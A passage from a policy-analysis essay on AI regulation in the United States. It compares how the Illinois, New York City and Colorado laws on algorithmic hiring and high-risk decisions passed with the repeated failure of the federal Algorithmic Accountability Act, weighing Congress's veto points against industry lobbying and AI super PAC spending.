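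Mayor Bill de Blasio, a Democrat, neither signed nor vetoed the bill. A veto would probably have failed, since the council had just passed the bill with 38 votes and needed only 34 to override. The mayor's 30 days to act ran out on December 10. Workforce Bulletin's *New York City Regulates Workplace Artificial Intelligence Recruitment and Selection Tools* (2021) dates the law from the next day, while the city clerk certified that the mayor returned the bill unsigned on December 13 (New York City Council's *Local Law No. 144 of 2021* (2021)). The bill became law only a few weeks before de Blasio and Cumbo left office at the end of that month.

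### Colorado, 2024

The Illinois and New York City laws each began with one legislator, while Colorado's grew out of a joint effort. In 2023 James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, and legislators from other states began meeting to compare ideas for AI bills, so that companies would not face different definitions in every state. The group had members from both parties and about thirty states, and the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, convened its meetings. Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of the Colorado Senate, was a member.

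Maroney and Rodriguez both introduced bills in 2024 requiring developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in consequential decisions. Maroney's bill, SB 2, also covered subjects such as fake sexual imagery and AI training for workers.

The Connecticut Senate passed SB 2 by 24 to 12 in April. Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, thought it was too early for a single state to regulate AI in this way and told legislators he might veto the bill. House leaders never called a vote on it, and it died when the session ended on May 8.

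Rodriguez introduced his bill, SB 24-205, on April 10, and Representatives Brianna Titone and Manny Rutinel sponsored it in the House (InsuranceNewsNet's *Colo. Gov. Polis Takes Action on Bills*). The Senate approved it on May 3, and the House passed it on May 8, the last day of the session in both Colorado and Connecticut. Illinois had taken three and a half months to pass a much simpler bill through both chambers. Colorado's faster schedule left legislators little time to settle how the new duties would work, a problem Governor Polis raised almost at once.

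Colorado's bill met more opposition than those in Illinois or New York City. The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* gives the votes as 28 to 7 in the Senate and 41 to 22 in the House, where half a dozen Democrats joined most Republicans in voting no. The site belongs to the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, which had an interest in the bill, but vote counts are easy to check. In the Senate, only six of the twelve Republicans voted no.

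Polis could have vetoed the bill without being overridden. The legislature had adjourned, and the 41 House votes for the bill were in any case three short of the two-thirds needed. He signed it on May 17 and attached a letter to lawmakers. According to The Colorado Sun (2024), he thanked the sponsors in the letter for their interest in preventing discrimination before turning to his reservations.

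Governor Jared Polis thought Colorado's AI act would create a complicated compliance system for companies that build or use AI in the state, and that a patchwork of state rules could hold back innovation and competition. He also objected that the act regulated the results of using AI regardless of a company's intent, while discrimination laws, as he described them, generally prohibit intentional conduct. He asked legislators to reconsider this approach before the act took effect.

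That last objection is weaker than it sounds, because federal employment law already covered neutral practices that have discriminatory effects. The US Supreme Court held this in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, and Congress wrote the rule into the statute in 1991. An employer in Denver was already liable for a screening test that disadvantaged women without good reason. Colorado's act added a duty to look for such effects in advance, across many more kinds of decision, and to keep records of the search. Polis had better reason to worry about the cost of that duty.

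In his letter, Polis also urged Congress to adopt a single national approach that would displace state laws, including the one he was signing. He asked Colorado's legislators to amend the act if Congress did nothing. The 2025 Algorithmic Accountability Act would instead set minimum requirements and let states go further.

The start date of February 1, 2026, probably helped persuade Polis to sign a law he disliked so much. It gave the legislature its whole 2025 session to change the act before any company had to comply, and Polis could hope that signing it would start a national debate in the meantime. Lamont had similar doubts about a similar bill and let it fail.

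### What the three laws had in common

Democrats controlled the legislature and the executive in all three places. Their control mattered a great deal in Colorado, where most House Republicans voted no, but little in Illinois, where every Republican senator voted yes. It was not enough to pass a broad bill in Connecticut, where Democrats also controlled the government.

All three sponsors were better placed to advance their bills than Wyden, Booker and Clarke, who have also been persistent, introducing their federal bill four times. Cumbo and Rodriguez were majority leaders, with a large say over which bills reached the floor. Andrade led no chamber, but he chaired a committee on technology, and his bill was so modest that it needed little help. None of the federal sponsors has chaired the committee that received their bill or run the floor of either chamber.

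Each law also built on existing law. Illinois had required consent to collect biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans, since 2008, and Andrade's bill applied much the same idea to interviews. New York's law added a test to the city's ban on job discrimination. In 2021, Colorado had passed a law on insurers' use of algorithms and a privacy act, with Rodriguez as a sponsor, that lets people opt out of some automated profiling.

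Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans employment discrimination, gave federal lawmakers a similar foundation. In December 2020, ten senators, including Booker, urged the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, to investigate biased hiring software. The agency announced an initiative on the subject in October 2021, just before New York's vote (Brookings' *Why New York City is cracking down on AI in hiring*). Members of Congress could therefore get some action on hiring without passing a bill, which may have made a new law seem less urgent.

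The clearest difference among the three is that broader laws drew more opposition. The Illinois Senate voted unanimously to require that applicants be notified. In New York City, about 10% of the council members who voted opposed a yearly audit for hiring tools. In Colorado, 35% of the House members who voted opposed an act that covered many kinds of decisions and required companies to prevent harm. Legislators and civil rights groups complained that the first two bills were too weak, while Colorado's governor thought the state's act went too far.

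The Algorithmic Accountability Act is much closer to Colorado's 2024 act than to Andrade's bill, so Colorado is the better guide to how it might do in a floor vote. About 13% of Colorado's House Democrats voted no, and the bill passed because the party held 46 of the 65 seats. If the same share of a US House majority of 220 Democrats voted no, about 190 would be left, short of the 218 needed, and the sponsors would have to find nearly thirty Republican votes. That is possible, since half the Republicans in the Colorado Senate voted for the act, but the Colorado House vote gives no reason to expect it would be easy.

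## The view that Congress has more ways to stop a bill

Some members of Congress say the problem is Congress itself. In September 2026, as three senators promoted AI bills and the heads of several AI companies asked for regulation, the Associated Press asked members of both parties whether anything would pass. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, listed Congress's unfinished work, including a budget, and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, answered, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Stanciuc (2026) relays both remarks in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

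On this view, the Algorithmic Accountability Act failed, as most federal bills do, because Congress has so many points at which a bill can be stopped. States have fewer, and with fifty legislatures trying, a bill is more likely to pass in at least one.

### The case for it

George Tsebelis's *Veto Players* (2002) defines a veto player as a person or group who must agree before the law can change. The more veto players there are, or the further apart their views, the fewer changes they all prefer to the existing law.

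Keith Krehbiel developed a version of this view for the US Congress in *Pivotal Politics* (1998). If the 100 senators stood in a line, from the one who most wants a bill to the one who most opposes it, the bill's fate would depend on the 60th, because ending debate takes 60 votes. If that senator prefers current law, the bill fails, even if the 59 before them all want it. If the president opposes the bill, it needs two-thirds of each chamber, so in the Senate its fate depends on the 67th senator.

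In 2022, Democrats and their allies held 50 Senate seats, so a bill that divided the parties needed the support of the tenth most sympathetic Republican to reach 60 votes. Where a state senate can pass a bill with a simple majority, the deciding vote belongs to the senator in the middle, who in Colorado in 2024 was a Democrat.

Extra stages also lower a bill's odds of passing. If a bill had an even chance at each stage, for example, it would pass one time in eight with three stages and one time in 64 with six. This exaggerates the effect because the stages are not independent. A bill that most legislators want will tend to clear every stage, while one that few want will fail at the first. So it matters whether the Algorithmic Accountability Act had broad support that a few people blocked, or little support to begin with.

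### Four versions, two hearings

Every version went to the Senate Commerce Committee and the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and none has had a recorded markup. The sponsor counts below include the lead sponsors, all of whom are Democrats.

| Version | House sponsors | Senate sponsors | Known hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 32 | 2 | None |
| 2022 | 40 | 10 | House subcommittee, March 1, 2022 |
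| 2023 | 16 | 12 | House subcommittee, April 17, 2024 |
| 2025 | 31 | 8 | None |

LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019* (2019) shows no action on the first House bill after its referral to a subcommittee. The bill may still have had a hearing, because LegiScan's histories leave hearings out. For example, LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022* (2022) also ends with the referral, although that bill did get a hearing.

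Democrats ran that hearing, and House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Holding Big Tech Accountable* (2022) lists the bill among the legislation before the subcommittee. The hearing came at a poor time, five days after Russia invaded Ukraine, and S&P Global (2022) reported that members of both parties opened by criticizing Russian disinformation on online platforms. The bill did not advance after the hearing.

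Republicans, who had taken over the House, gave the 2023 version its hearing. It was one of ten bills on the agenda, most about privacy or children's safety online. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who chaired the full committee, asked whether companies should have to carry out algorithmic impact assessments, the bill's central duty. Kara Frederick of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, agreed that they should. Tiber Creek Group's *Legislative Solutions to Protect Kids Online and Ensure Americans' Data Privacy Rights* (2024) also records support for such duties from two other witnesses, one from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and one from the Center for Democracy and Technology.

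Five weeks later the same subcommittee approved a children's safety bill and a draft privacy bill that had its own provisions on impact assessments. Akin Gump's *E&C Subcommittee Advances Privacy Bill with Revised Covered Algorithms Provision* (2024) does not mention Clarke's bill. Impact assessments had therefore passed a veto point in a Republican House, as part of a larger bill that Republicans had their own reasons to want. The privacy bill later failed too, but the subcommittee's approval suggests that the assessments were not what its Republicans objected to most.

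The 2025 version has had less attention. The U.S. Congress record of the Senate bill lists only two of the Commerce Committee's 28 members as cosponsors, both from among its 13 Democrats, and Wyden does not sit on the committee. The House sponsors are better placed, since Clarke and Robin Kelly both questioned witnesses at the 2024 hearing, but they are in the minority and cannot set the agenda.

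### From the chairman to the president

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, has chaired the Commerce Committee since January 2025. He told Politico in June 2026 that a planned markup of AI bills was for legislation with "a real chance of passing into law", and that he would first look at what the two parties could agree on. IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* adds that he would probably want the White House's approval before taking his package to the committee. A bill with 39 Democratic sponsors and no Republican ones would fail Cruz's test regardless of its contents.

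Cruz's approach also shows how a later veto point can stop a bill in committee. A chairman who expects the president to veto a bill, or expects it to fall short of 60 votes in the Senate, has little reason to spend committee time on it. The bill then appears to have died because of the committee, although the real obstacle was the expected veto or Senate vote.

Overlapping committees have been less of a problem for the Algorithmic Accountability Act than for some other AI bills. A law on hiring, lending, housing and medical care could interest half a dozen committees, but each version of the bill went to only one in each chamber, probably because the FTC would enforce it. By contrast, committee disputes slowed bills on frontier models in late 2026, according to a *New York Times* report cited in Faisal (2026), *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*.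 The Senate referral was a drawback for Wyden, who chaired a different committee, Finance, from 2021 to the start of 2025.

The Senate's 60-vote rule for ending debate matters even when nobody holds a vote. Leaders pass many minor bills by unanimous consent, which takes minutes but fails if a single senator objects. Overcoming the objection means going through the formal steps for ending debate, which can take several days. Leaders usually keep those days for nominations, budgets and their own priorities, so one objection can be enough to stop a bill.

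Individual senators blocked three AI bills in the summer of 2024. In June, Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, blocked the DEFIANCE Act, a bill on AI-made sexual images of real people. The next day, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer complained in the Senate that "only one member" had stopped a bipartisan bill, according to Axios' *Catch me up* (2024). In July, Amy Klobuchar tried to pass two bills on AI in elections that had already cleared the committee she chaired, but Deb Fischer, a Nebraska Republican, objected. Axios' *Tech policy bills to watch in the lame duck* (2024) concluded that the subject was at a standstill until after the election.

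The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act in January 2026, about nineteen months after Lummis objected, but a month later the House had still not passed it. Sarah Binder's *Stalemate* (2003) argues that disagreement between the two chambers is a major cause of gridlock in its own right. The Kids Online Safety Act is a good example. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in 2024 as part of a larger package, but it died in the House.

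Congress has little time even for bills that nobody strongly opposes. On July 31, 2024, the Senate Commerce Committee approved ten AI bills with bipartisan support. Mintz's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024) said at the time that they were unlikely to pass, because the Senate was about to leave for its August recess in an election year. One of them, the CREATE AI Act, would have set up a national research resource, a relatively uncontroversial idea. It did not become law, and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a new House version in 2025.

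Congress also had a crowded agenda in 2024. Roll Call's *Congress tech plate is full with little time at the table* (2024) reported that Schumer had held private briefings on AI in 2023 to build agreement on a broad bill but had still not said when he might propose one. The leaders of the House's AI task force said they did not plan to write a single broad bill.

The president can influence a bill long before he has the chance to veto it. In September 2026, Donald Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy", and House Speaker Mike Johnson mostly deferred to the White House, according to *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (Sloan and Jalonick, 2026).

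### September 2026 as a test

By then, AI had become far more prominent than when Wyden introduced his first bill. Warner's remark implies that Congress acts once a subject becomes urgent, and this period was a good test of that. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), a September 17 article in the trade publication Broadband Breakfast, reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. One of them would have required developers of advanced AI to report incidents and submit to outside audits.

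This resembles 2024, when ten bills cleared a Senate committee in the summer with almost no time left. But a few weeks is not a long wait for a House bill, particularly when the House is away for most of August. The report would be stronger evidence of obstruction if it had come six months later.

The House could also act when its leaders wanted to. In the same week it passed a bill that asked state regulators to consider a standard for charging data centers the full cost of new power. News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) called an electricity-cost measure "relatively toothless" and the only action on AI that Congress could plausibly take before the midterms.

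The House has no 60-vote rule, so its majority leaders could have scheduled any of the eleven bills and passed it with 218 votes or fewer. Speaker Johnson chose not to. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported that he promised "steady hands" but no legislation. The September test supports the claim that one powerful person can hold up a bill, even a bill with committee support. It gives less support to the claim that the number of veto points was decisive, since the Speaker's decision was enough to stop the bills.

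### The bill under Democratic control

Democrats held the presidency and both chambers in 2021 and 2022. Wyden and Clarke introduced the second version of their bill in February 2022, and it still got no further than a hearing.

Krehbiel's theory allows for this, since it predicts gridlock even when one party controls the whole government. With 50 Senate seats, Democrats needed ten Republicans, and the bill had none. The sponsors also introduced it more than halfway through the two-year Congress. House leaders could reasonably have thought a committee vote would waste time.

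However, House Democrats passed several bills in 2021 that had no realistic chance in the Senate, including one on voting and another on union organizing, to show what the party stood for and to put pressure on senators. They could have done the same for algorithmic accountability without Republican support. Jan Schakowsky, who chaired the subcommittee, and Frank Pallone, who chaired the full committee, gave the bill a hearing but then put their effort into a broader privacy bill.

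The sponsor counts support the same conclusion. The House version peaked in 2022 with 40 sponsors out of roughly 220 Democrats, and the Senate version had 10 out of 50. LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023* (2023) does not list Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, as a sponsor of the 2023 bill. Members can support a bill without sponsoring it, and many would probably have voted yes, but most Democrats did not sponsor it even though doing so takes little effort.

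The 60-vote rule explains why the bill could not have become law in 2022, but not why a Democratic-led committee never voted on it. The simplest explanation is that most Democrats had other priorities.

### An AI bill that did pass

Congress has passed at least one AI law that puts duties on private companies. The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request. Trump signed it on May 19, 2025. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) covers more than fifty bills and lists only this one as enacted.

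The TAKE IT DOWN Act went through the same veto points as every other bill, and it failed at the first attempt. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it on the same day in July 2024 as the CREATE AI Act, according to Axios' *Senate Commerce approves AI and telecom bills* (2024), but it had to start again the following year. By then its main Senate sponsor, Ted Cruz, was in a much better position to advance it because he had just become the committee's chairman. The House sponsor, Maria Elvira Salazar of Florida, was also a Republican, so the majority party in each chamber had a reason to make time for the bill.

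The bill also had to avoid objections on the Senate floor, so Cruz's chairmanship does not fully explain its passage. It had Democratic cosponsors, and Melania Trump, the first lady, campaigned for it. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent in February 2025, and the House passed it 409 to 2 in April.

The act's content made this easier. It deals with one kind of harm, whose victims can describe what happened to them, and few politicians want to defend the people who post such images. It requires platforms to respond to individual complaints but not to study their own systems for possible harms, as the Algorithmic Accountability Act would require of employers and lenders. Civil liberties groups warned that platforms would remove lawful posts to be safe, but they persuaded almost nobody in Congress.

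The DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue the people who make or spread sexual deepfakes, covers nearly the same subject as the TAKE IT DOWN Act but has taken longer. This suggests that a seemingly modest difference in how the law would work, or in which senator happened to object, could delay a bill by a year or two, which is good evidence that veto points matter. But a narrow bill with an influential Republican sponsor can get past all of them in four months, as the TAKE IT DOWN Act did.

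Comparing Congress with the states leads to a similar conclusion. The Illinois, New York City and Colorado laws each passed with votes from more than 60% of the seats in every chamber, including the Colorado House, where the vote was closest. A rule like the US Senate's 60-vote requirement would not have stopped any of them. Colorado's large Democratic majority helped its law pass, and neither party has had a majority of that size in the US Senate for more than a decade.

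Colorado also limits a committee chairman's power to ignore a bill. Since voters amended the state constitution in 1988, legislative committees have had to consider the merits of every bill referred to them. Rodriguez was majority leader and had little need for this rule. But if Congress had the same rule, each of Wyden and Clarke's four bills would have had a committee vote, and the public would know which Democrats supported them.

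### State bills that failed

Most state AI bills fail too. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group that disputes the complaint about a patchwork of state laws, cites a database of 1,065 state AI bills active in 2025. Governors had signed 219 of them, or 21%, by August. That figure covers AI bills of every kind, including many that are much easier to pass than an accountability law.

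A narrow subject does not guarantee that a bill will pass. MultiState's *Despite Narrow Focus, AI Bills Stall in State Legislatures* counted 65 bills on insurers' use of AI, 54 of which never left the chamber where they began. Legislators in 23 states introduced 51 bills on software that helps landlords set rents, and none became law. Five got out of their first chamber, and one reached a governor. Polis vetoed that bill in Colorado a year after he had reluctantly signed the AI act.

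The broad accountability bills did no better. Connecticut's failed in 2024, and in 2025 the state's Senate passed another that the House again did not take up. Virginia's Democratic legislature passed a bill in 2025, but Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it.

California is harder to explain by veto points, because Democrats held the governorship and more than two-thirds of both chambers. In 2023, Democratic Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill to require impact assessments of automated decision tools, but it died in committee. Her second attempt, AB 2930, passed the Assembly in 2024. The Senate then narrowed it to employment decisions, and she shelved it at the end of the session.

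The District of Columbia's legislature is a single council of 13 members, most of them Democrats. In December 2021, Karl Racine, then the District's attorney general, proposed the Stop Discrimination by Algorithms Act. It would have banned discriminatory algorithms in areas such as credit, housing and jobs, and required yearly audits. The council let it lapse at the end of 2022, and a second version lapsed two years later.

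Those are seven failures, against one success in Colorado. If Congress had the same one-in-eight chance of passing each broad accountability bill it considered, the chance of all four federal versions failing would be (7/8)⁴, or about 59%. So the federal record is what one would expect even if Congress were no worse than these states at passing such bills. The true state rate is probably lower than one in eight, because this count leaves out bills that attracted little notice, and a lower rate would make four federal failures even less surprising.

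The calculation treats the four federal versions as separate attempts, which favors the view that Congress is unusually obstructive. They had the same lead sponsors and much the same opponents, so they may be little more than one attempt that lasted seven years. On the other hand, a one-in-eight chance may make Congress look less obstructive than it is, since the state bills usually got further. Connecticut's passed one chamber twice, Virginia's passed both, and California's second bill passed one. No version of the Algorithmic Accountability Act has had a committee vote.

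The District's bills are the hardest to explain if the number of veto points decides whether a bill passes. They needed a majority of the 13-member council and the mayor's consent, after which Congress would have had a short period to object, but they never got the majority. New York City's council, which also has a single chamber with a large Democratic majority, passed a law that covered only hiring and promotion.

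## The view that industry lobbying explains the difference

Most Democrats in Congress never sponsored the Algorithmic Accountability Act, and corporate lobbying may be one reason. Tanglis and O’Grady (2026) made this argument about AI regulation in general in *Generative Influence*, a study of federal lobbying by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen. They wrote that a surge of mostly corporate lobbyists had "effectively throttled" federal rules on AI.

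### The argument and its rival

Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organize more easily than large groups whose members each have little. Suppose, with invented figures, that impact assessments would cost 5,000 companies $200,000 a year each, and that 100 million applicants and borrowers would each gain $15 a year from fairer decisions. The public would gain $1.5 billion a year and the companies would lose $1 billion, so the bill would be worth passing. But almost nobody would write to a senator over $15, while a company might well pay $10,000 in trade association dues to stop the bill.

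Those companies can easily block a bill in Congress, because they don't need to win a vote or even an argument if one committee chair leaves it off the agenda. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 federal issues for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) and found that policy on most of them did not change over four years. The side defending existing policy usually won, but the side with more money did not reliably win.

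State sponsors may be able to pass a bill before businesses organize against it. Colorado's 2024 bill went from introduction to final passage in 28 days, and Illinois businesses seem to have noticed Andrade's bill only after the House had passed it. A company that wanted to stop every such bill would have to watch fifty legislatures, some of which meet for only a few months a year.

However, lobbyists may have more influence in the states, because many state legislators work part-time and have few staff. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez found in 2014 that state legislators with less time and staff relied more on model bills from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group that brings businesses and conservative lawmakers together. If lobbying were the main obstacle, lobbyists should find it easier to block bills in a legislature with little staff than in Congress.

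A rival explanation is that companies stopped the bills by giving legislators accurate information about them. Some of the federal bill's duties would be hard to meet, especially for an employer that buys its software, and a lobbyist who says so is right, whatever the motive. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in 2006 that lobbying mostly works this way, as a subsidy of information and labor to legislators who already share the lobbyist's aims.

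The two readings predict different outcomes. If a committee likes a bill's aim but learns that the bill is unworkable, it should fix the bill. The Illinois Senate did this with the video interview bill, and New York City's council rewrote its bill over a year. The federal sponsors also revised theirs. In 2019 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organization takes money from technology companies, complained that the first version held algorithms to a higher standard than human decisions. Later versions concentrated on critical decisions, and the 2025 Senate text excuses companies from most requirements they cannot meet. None of these revisions got the bill a markup, so the drafting problems were probably not the main obstacle. Accurate information could still have led a committee to think the whole idea too costly.

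### What federal filings show

Lobbyists who contact Congress or federal agencies must file quarterly reports that name their clients and describe the issues they worked on. Tanglis and O'Grady searched the House's copies of these reports for artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles, data centers and a few related terms. They counted each lobbyist who mentioned any of these terms at least once in a year.

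| Year | Lobbyists who reported AI issues | Share of all federal lobbyists | Clients | Algorithmic Accountability Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,311 | 11% | 315 | First version pending |
| 2021 | 1,269 | 10% | 283 | None pending |
| 2022 | 1,332 | 11% | 304 | Second version introduced |
| 2023 | 2,210 | 17% | 594 | Third version introduced |
| 2024 | 3,101 | 24% | 821 | Third version pending |
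| 2025 | 3,570 | 26% | 1,024 | Fourth version introduced |

Lobbying on AI rose too late to explain the bill's first two failures. It was flat through 2022, when the second version stalled. A smaller number of lobbyists might still have been enough, since a bill with so few sponsors is easy to stop.

Most of the lobbying came from business. Tanglis and O'Grady counted 5,016 pairings of a lobbyist and a client for corporations and their trade groups in 2025, and 1,094 for everyone else, including unions, universities and advocacy groups. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55. Most of the activity came from outside the technology industry as usually defined. This is consistent with the scope of the accountability bills, which would cover hospitals, insurers and retailers as well as software companies.

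The sums are large but hard to interpret. Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Meta spent $26.29 million on lobbying that year, but that figure covers everything Meta lobbied on. Federal reports give one total per client each quarter and do not divide it by subject.

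The reports also don't require a client to state which side it is on. Some clients mainly want news. One lobbyist told Bloomberg Government that companies and universities "want to be in the know" about Washington. Others lobby on different subjects. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter of 2026 on matters that included export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). An increase in that kind of lobbying is almost no evidence about lobbying on hiring software.

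A better search would use bill numbers such as S. 2164, which lobbyists often list. It would show who was following the Algorithmic Accountability Act, though not what they told the committee. Tanglis and O'Grady acknowledge that their search terms miss some lobbying. Lobbying reports also leave out most advertising, grants to think tanks and conversations with people who are not registered as lobbyists. No filing can show what Congress would have done without the lobbying, so "throttled" is the study's interpretation, which its counts do not test.

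Colorado's lobbying disclosures are more informative than the federal reports because lobbyists there must report which bills a client cares about and its position on each, such as supporting, opposing, seeking amendments or only monitoring. Registrations on the 2024 act and its 2026 replacement can therefore show which clients opposed them and which were only monitoring. Even so, counting opponents is a poor way to measure influence. A hospital association with one lobbyist whom every legislator knows may matter more than ten companies that each register an objection. Clients seeking amendments would also register the same way whether they wanted to improve the bill or gut it.

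Kevin Wei and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence regulation. Fifteen described agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems policymakers take up, and thirteen described direct advocacy. The interviews are a useful guide to where to look for industry influence, but they record what experts believe happens and do not trace any particular bill.

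### Trade groups and the federal bill

Business groups differed on impact assessments. BSA | The Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and the human resources software maker Workday, asked Congress to require them for high-risk uses of AI. Its president, Victoria Espinel, made the request to a Senate Commerce subcommittee on September 12, 2023, nine days before Wyden, Booker and Clarke introduced the third version of their bill. Large software companies often do such assessments already, so a national requirement would cost them less than it would cost smaller rivals.

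The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents the employers, lenders and insurers that would have to assess the AI systems they buy, has focused on stopping state rules. In 2025, it and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, backed a federal moratorium on such rules. CCIA estimated that a ten-year pause would save the federal government $600 billion through cheaper procurement and higher tax revenue from faster growth (S&P Global, 2025). Lobbyists supply legislators with information, but this estimate depends heavily on how much state laws slow the economy, which the two sides dispute.

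The 2024 privacy bill is the clearest federal case of lawmakers removing accountability rules rather than ignoring them. A House subcommittee approved a draft with impact assessments in May. In June a new draft dropped them, along with a ban on discriminatory uses of personal data, and civil rights groups turned against the bill. The full committee then cancelled its markup. Business groups had lobbied hard on the bill, above all against letting individuals sue, but House Republican leaders also disliked it, so it is difficult to say how much either contributed to the cut.

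### Vendors and the laws that passed

Companies have also helped pass laws. HireVue supported the Illinois act, and another vendor lobbied for the New York City bill.

The vendor was Pymetrics, a New York company that assessed job applicants with online games. The Associated Press reported in November 2021 that Pymetrics had lobbied for Local Law 144, and that the law favored companies like it that already published fairness audits. Pymetrics adjusted its models until different groups passed at similar rates, using the four-fifths guideline as its test. It had paid researchers at Northeastern University to audit its software, and they found that it met that guideline. The impact ratio at the center of the city's law makes the same comparison of pass rates, so the law required Pymetrics's competitors to take a kind of test that Pymetrics had already passed.

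This gives some support to the civil rights groups that warned in 2020 that the bill would give vendors cover. A vendor that wants to sell to nervous employers gains from a legal requirement it can easily meet, and gains more if the law does not address accessibility or whether the games predict job performance. But the council also adopted some of the groups' demands. Pymetrics's lobbying is on record, but that does not show it wrote any particular clause.

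The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection then had to write the detailed rules, which took two drafts and two public hearings. Employers' groups wanted a narrow definition of the tools the law covers, while civil rights groups wanted a broad one. Steve Lohr reported in *The New York Times* in May 2023 that the public had sent in more than 100,000 words of comments, and that critics thought the city had been too sympathetic to business.

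The comments probably narrowed the law less than those critics feared, because the department's first draft, in September 2022, was already narrow. It set the same three conditions as the final rule, except that the third covered an employer that used the score to "overrule or modify" conclusions reached in other ways. The second draft, in December, removed "or modify". Suppose a recruiter ranks an applicant fifth, and a low score from video software moves her down to ninth but leaves her on the interview list. The first draft might have required an audit of that software, but the final rule probably does not.

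Other changes went the opposite way. The department barred auditors with a financial interest in the vendor, and the final rule widened the range of software techniques it covers. The most important choice, to exclude software that is only one of several equally weighted factors, came before the public had commented on any draft. If companies influenced that choice, they did so less visibly than through public comments.

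Workday's role was broader. The Record, a news site that covers cybersecurity, reported in March 2024 that the company had helped shape the language of AI bills in several states. Workday had an interest in the subject because Derek Mobley, a job applicant, had sued it in 2023, claiming that its screening software discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday denied this. The company has argued publicly for impact assessments, which it says build trust in AI.

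A single phrase in such bills can determine whether a vendor's customers are covered. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's 2023 California bill covered a tool only if it made a consequential decision or was a "controlling factor" in one. An employer whose recruiters gave a video score 40% of the weight could argue that the score did not control the decision. Colorado's 2024 act used "substantial factor", which covered anything that helped make the decision and could change the result. Under the California wording, a vendor could publicly support a law on automated hiring while most of its customers fell outside it.

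The Future of Privacy Forum, which convened the meetings of the multistate group of legislators that led to Colorado's act, receives much of its funding from companies, including large technology firms. This doesn't mean that companies drafted the Colorado bill, which most business groups disliked. But companies that expected to face a state law had good reason to want the same definitions in every state, and the legislators wanted that too.

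These cases weaken the simple version of the lobbying argument, in which industry blocks laws in Congress but organizes too late to stop them in the states. Illinois businesses won their changes within two months, and a vendor was involved in New York City's bill before it passed. Companies often had enough time to organize, and they used it to change bills they expected to pass. In Congress, they had little reason to work on improving a bill that was not advancing.

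### Election money in 2026

Companies and their executives can also influence legislators by spending on elections. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it does not coordinate with a candidate. The largest network of AI super PACs, Leading the Future, started in August 2025, after three versions of the Algorithmic Accountability Act had lapsed. Its spending therefore cannot explain why they failed, though it could affect what the next Congress does.

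Leading the Future wants one national set of AI rules that would override stricter state laws. Its model is Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, which spent heavily against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024 and took credit when he lost. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million.

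Sources give different totals for the network's fundraising. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker built from federal election filings, lists $80.8 million raised and $37.6 million spent across 50 races. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that the network had announced more than $140 million by April. Both figures may be accurate, because announced totals can include pledges and the network has a nonprofit arm that does not have to disclose its donors.

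Its main opponent is Public First, a network that favors stronger safeguards and had spent $23.3 million in the filings counted by Citation Needed. Anthropic has disclosed a $20 million gift to Public First's parent nonprofit, which said in June that it had raised $80 million in all, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the money on condition that it not be spent on elections. The condition may matter less than it appears to, because money for other activities can free up funds for campaigns.

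The two networks fought hardest over one House seat in New York City. Alex Bores, a Democratic state legislator, had sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's law on the safety of frontier models. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him in the June primary. Public First spent about $15 million to support him, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Leading the Future defeated Bores, but he came a close second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and was hardly an opponent of regulation.

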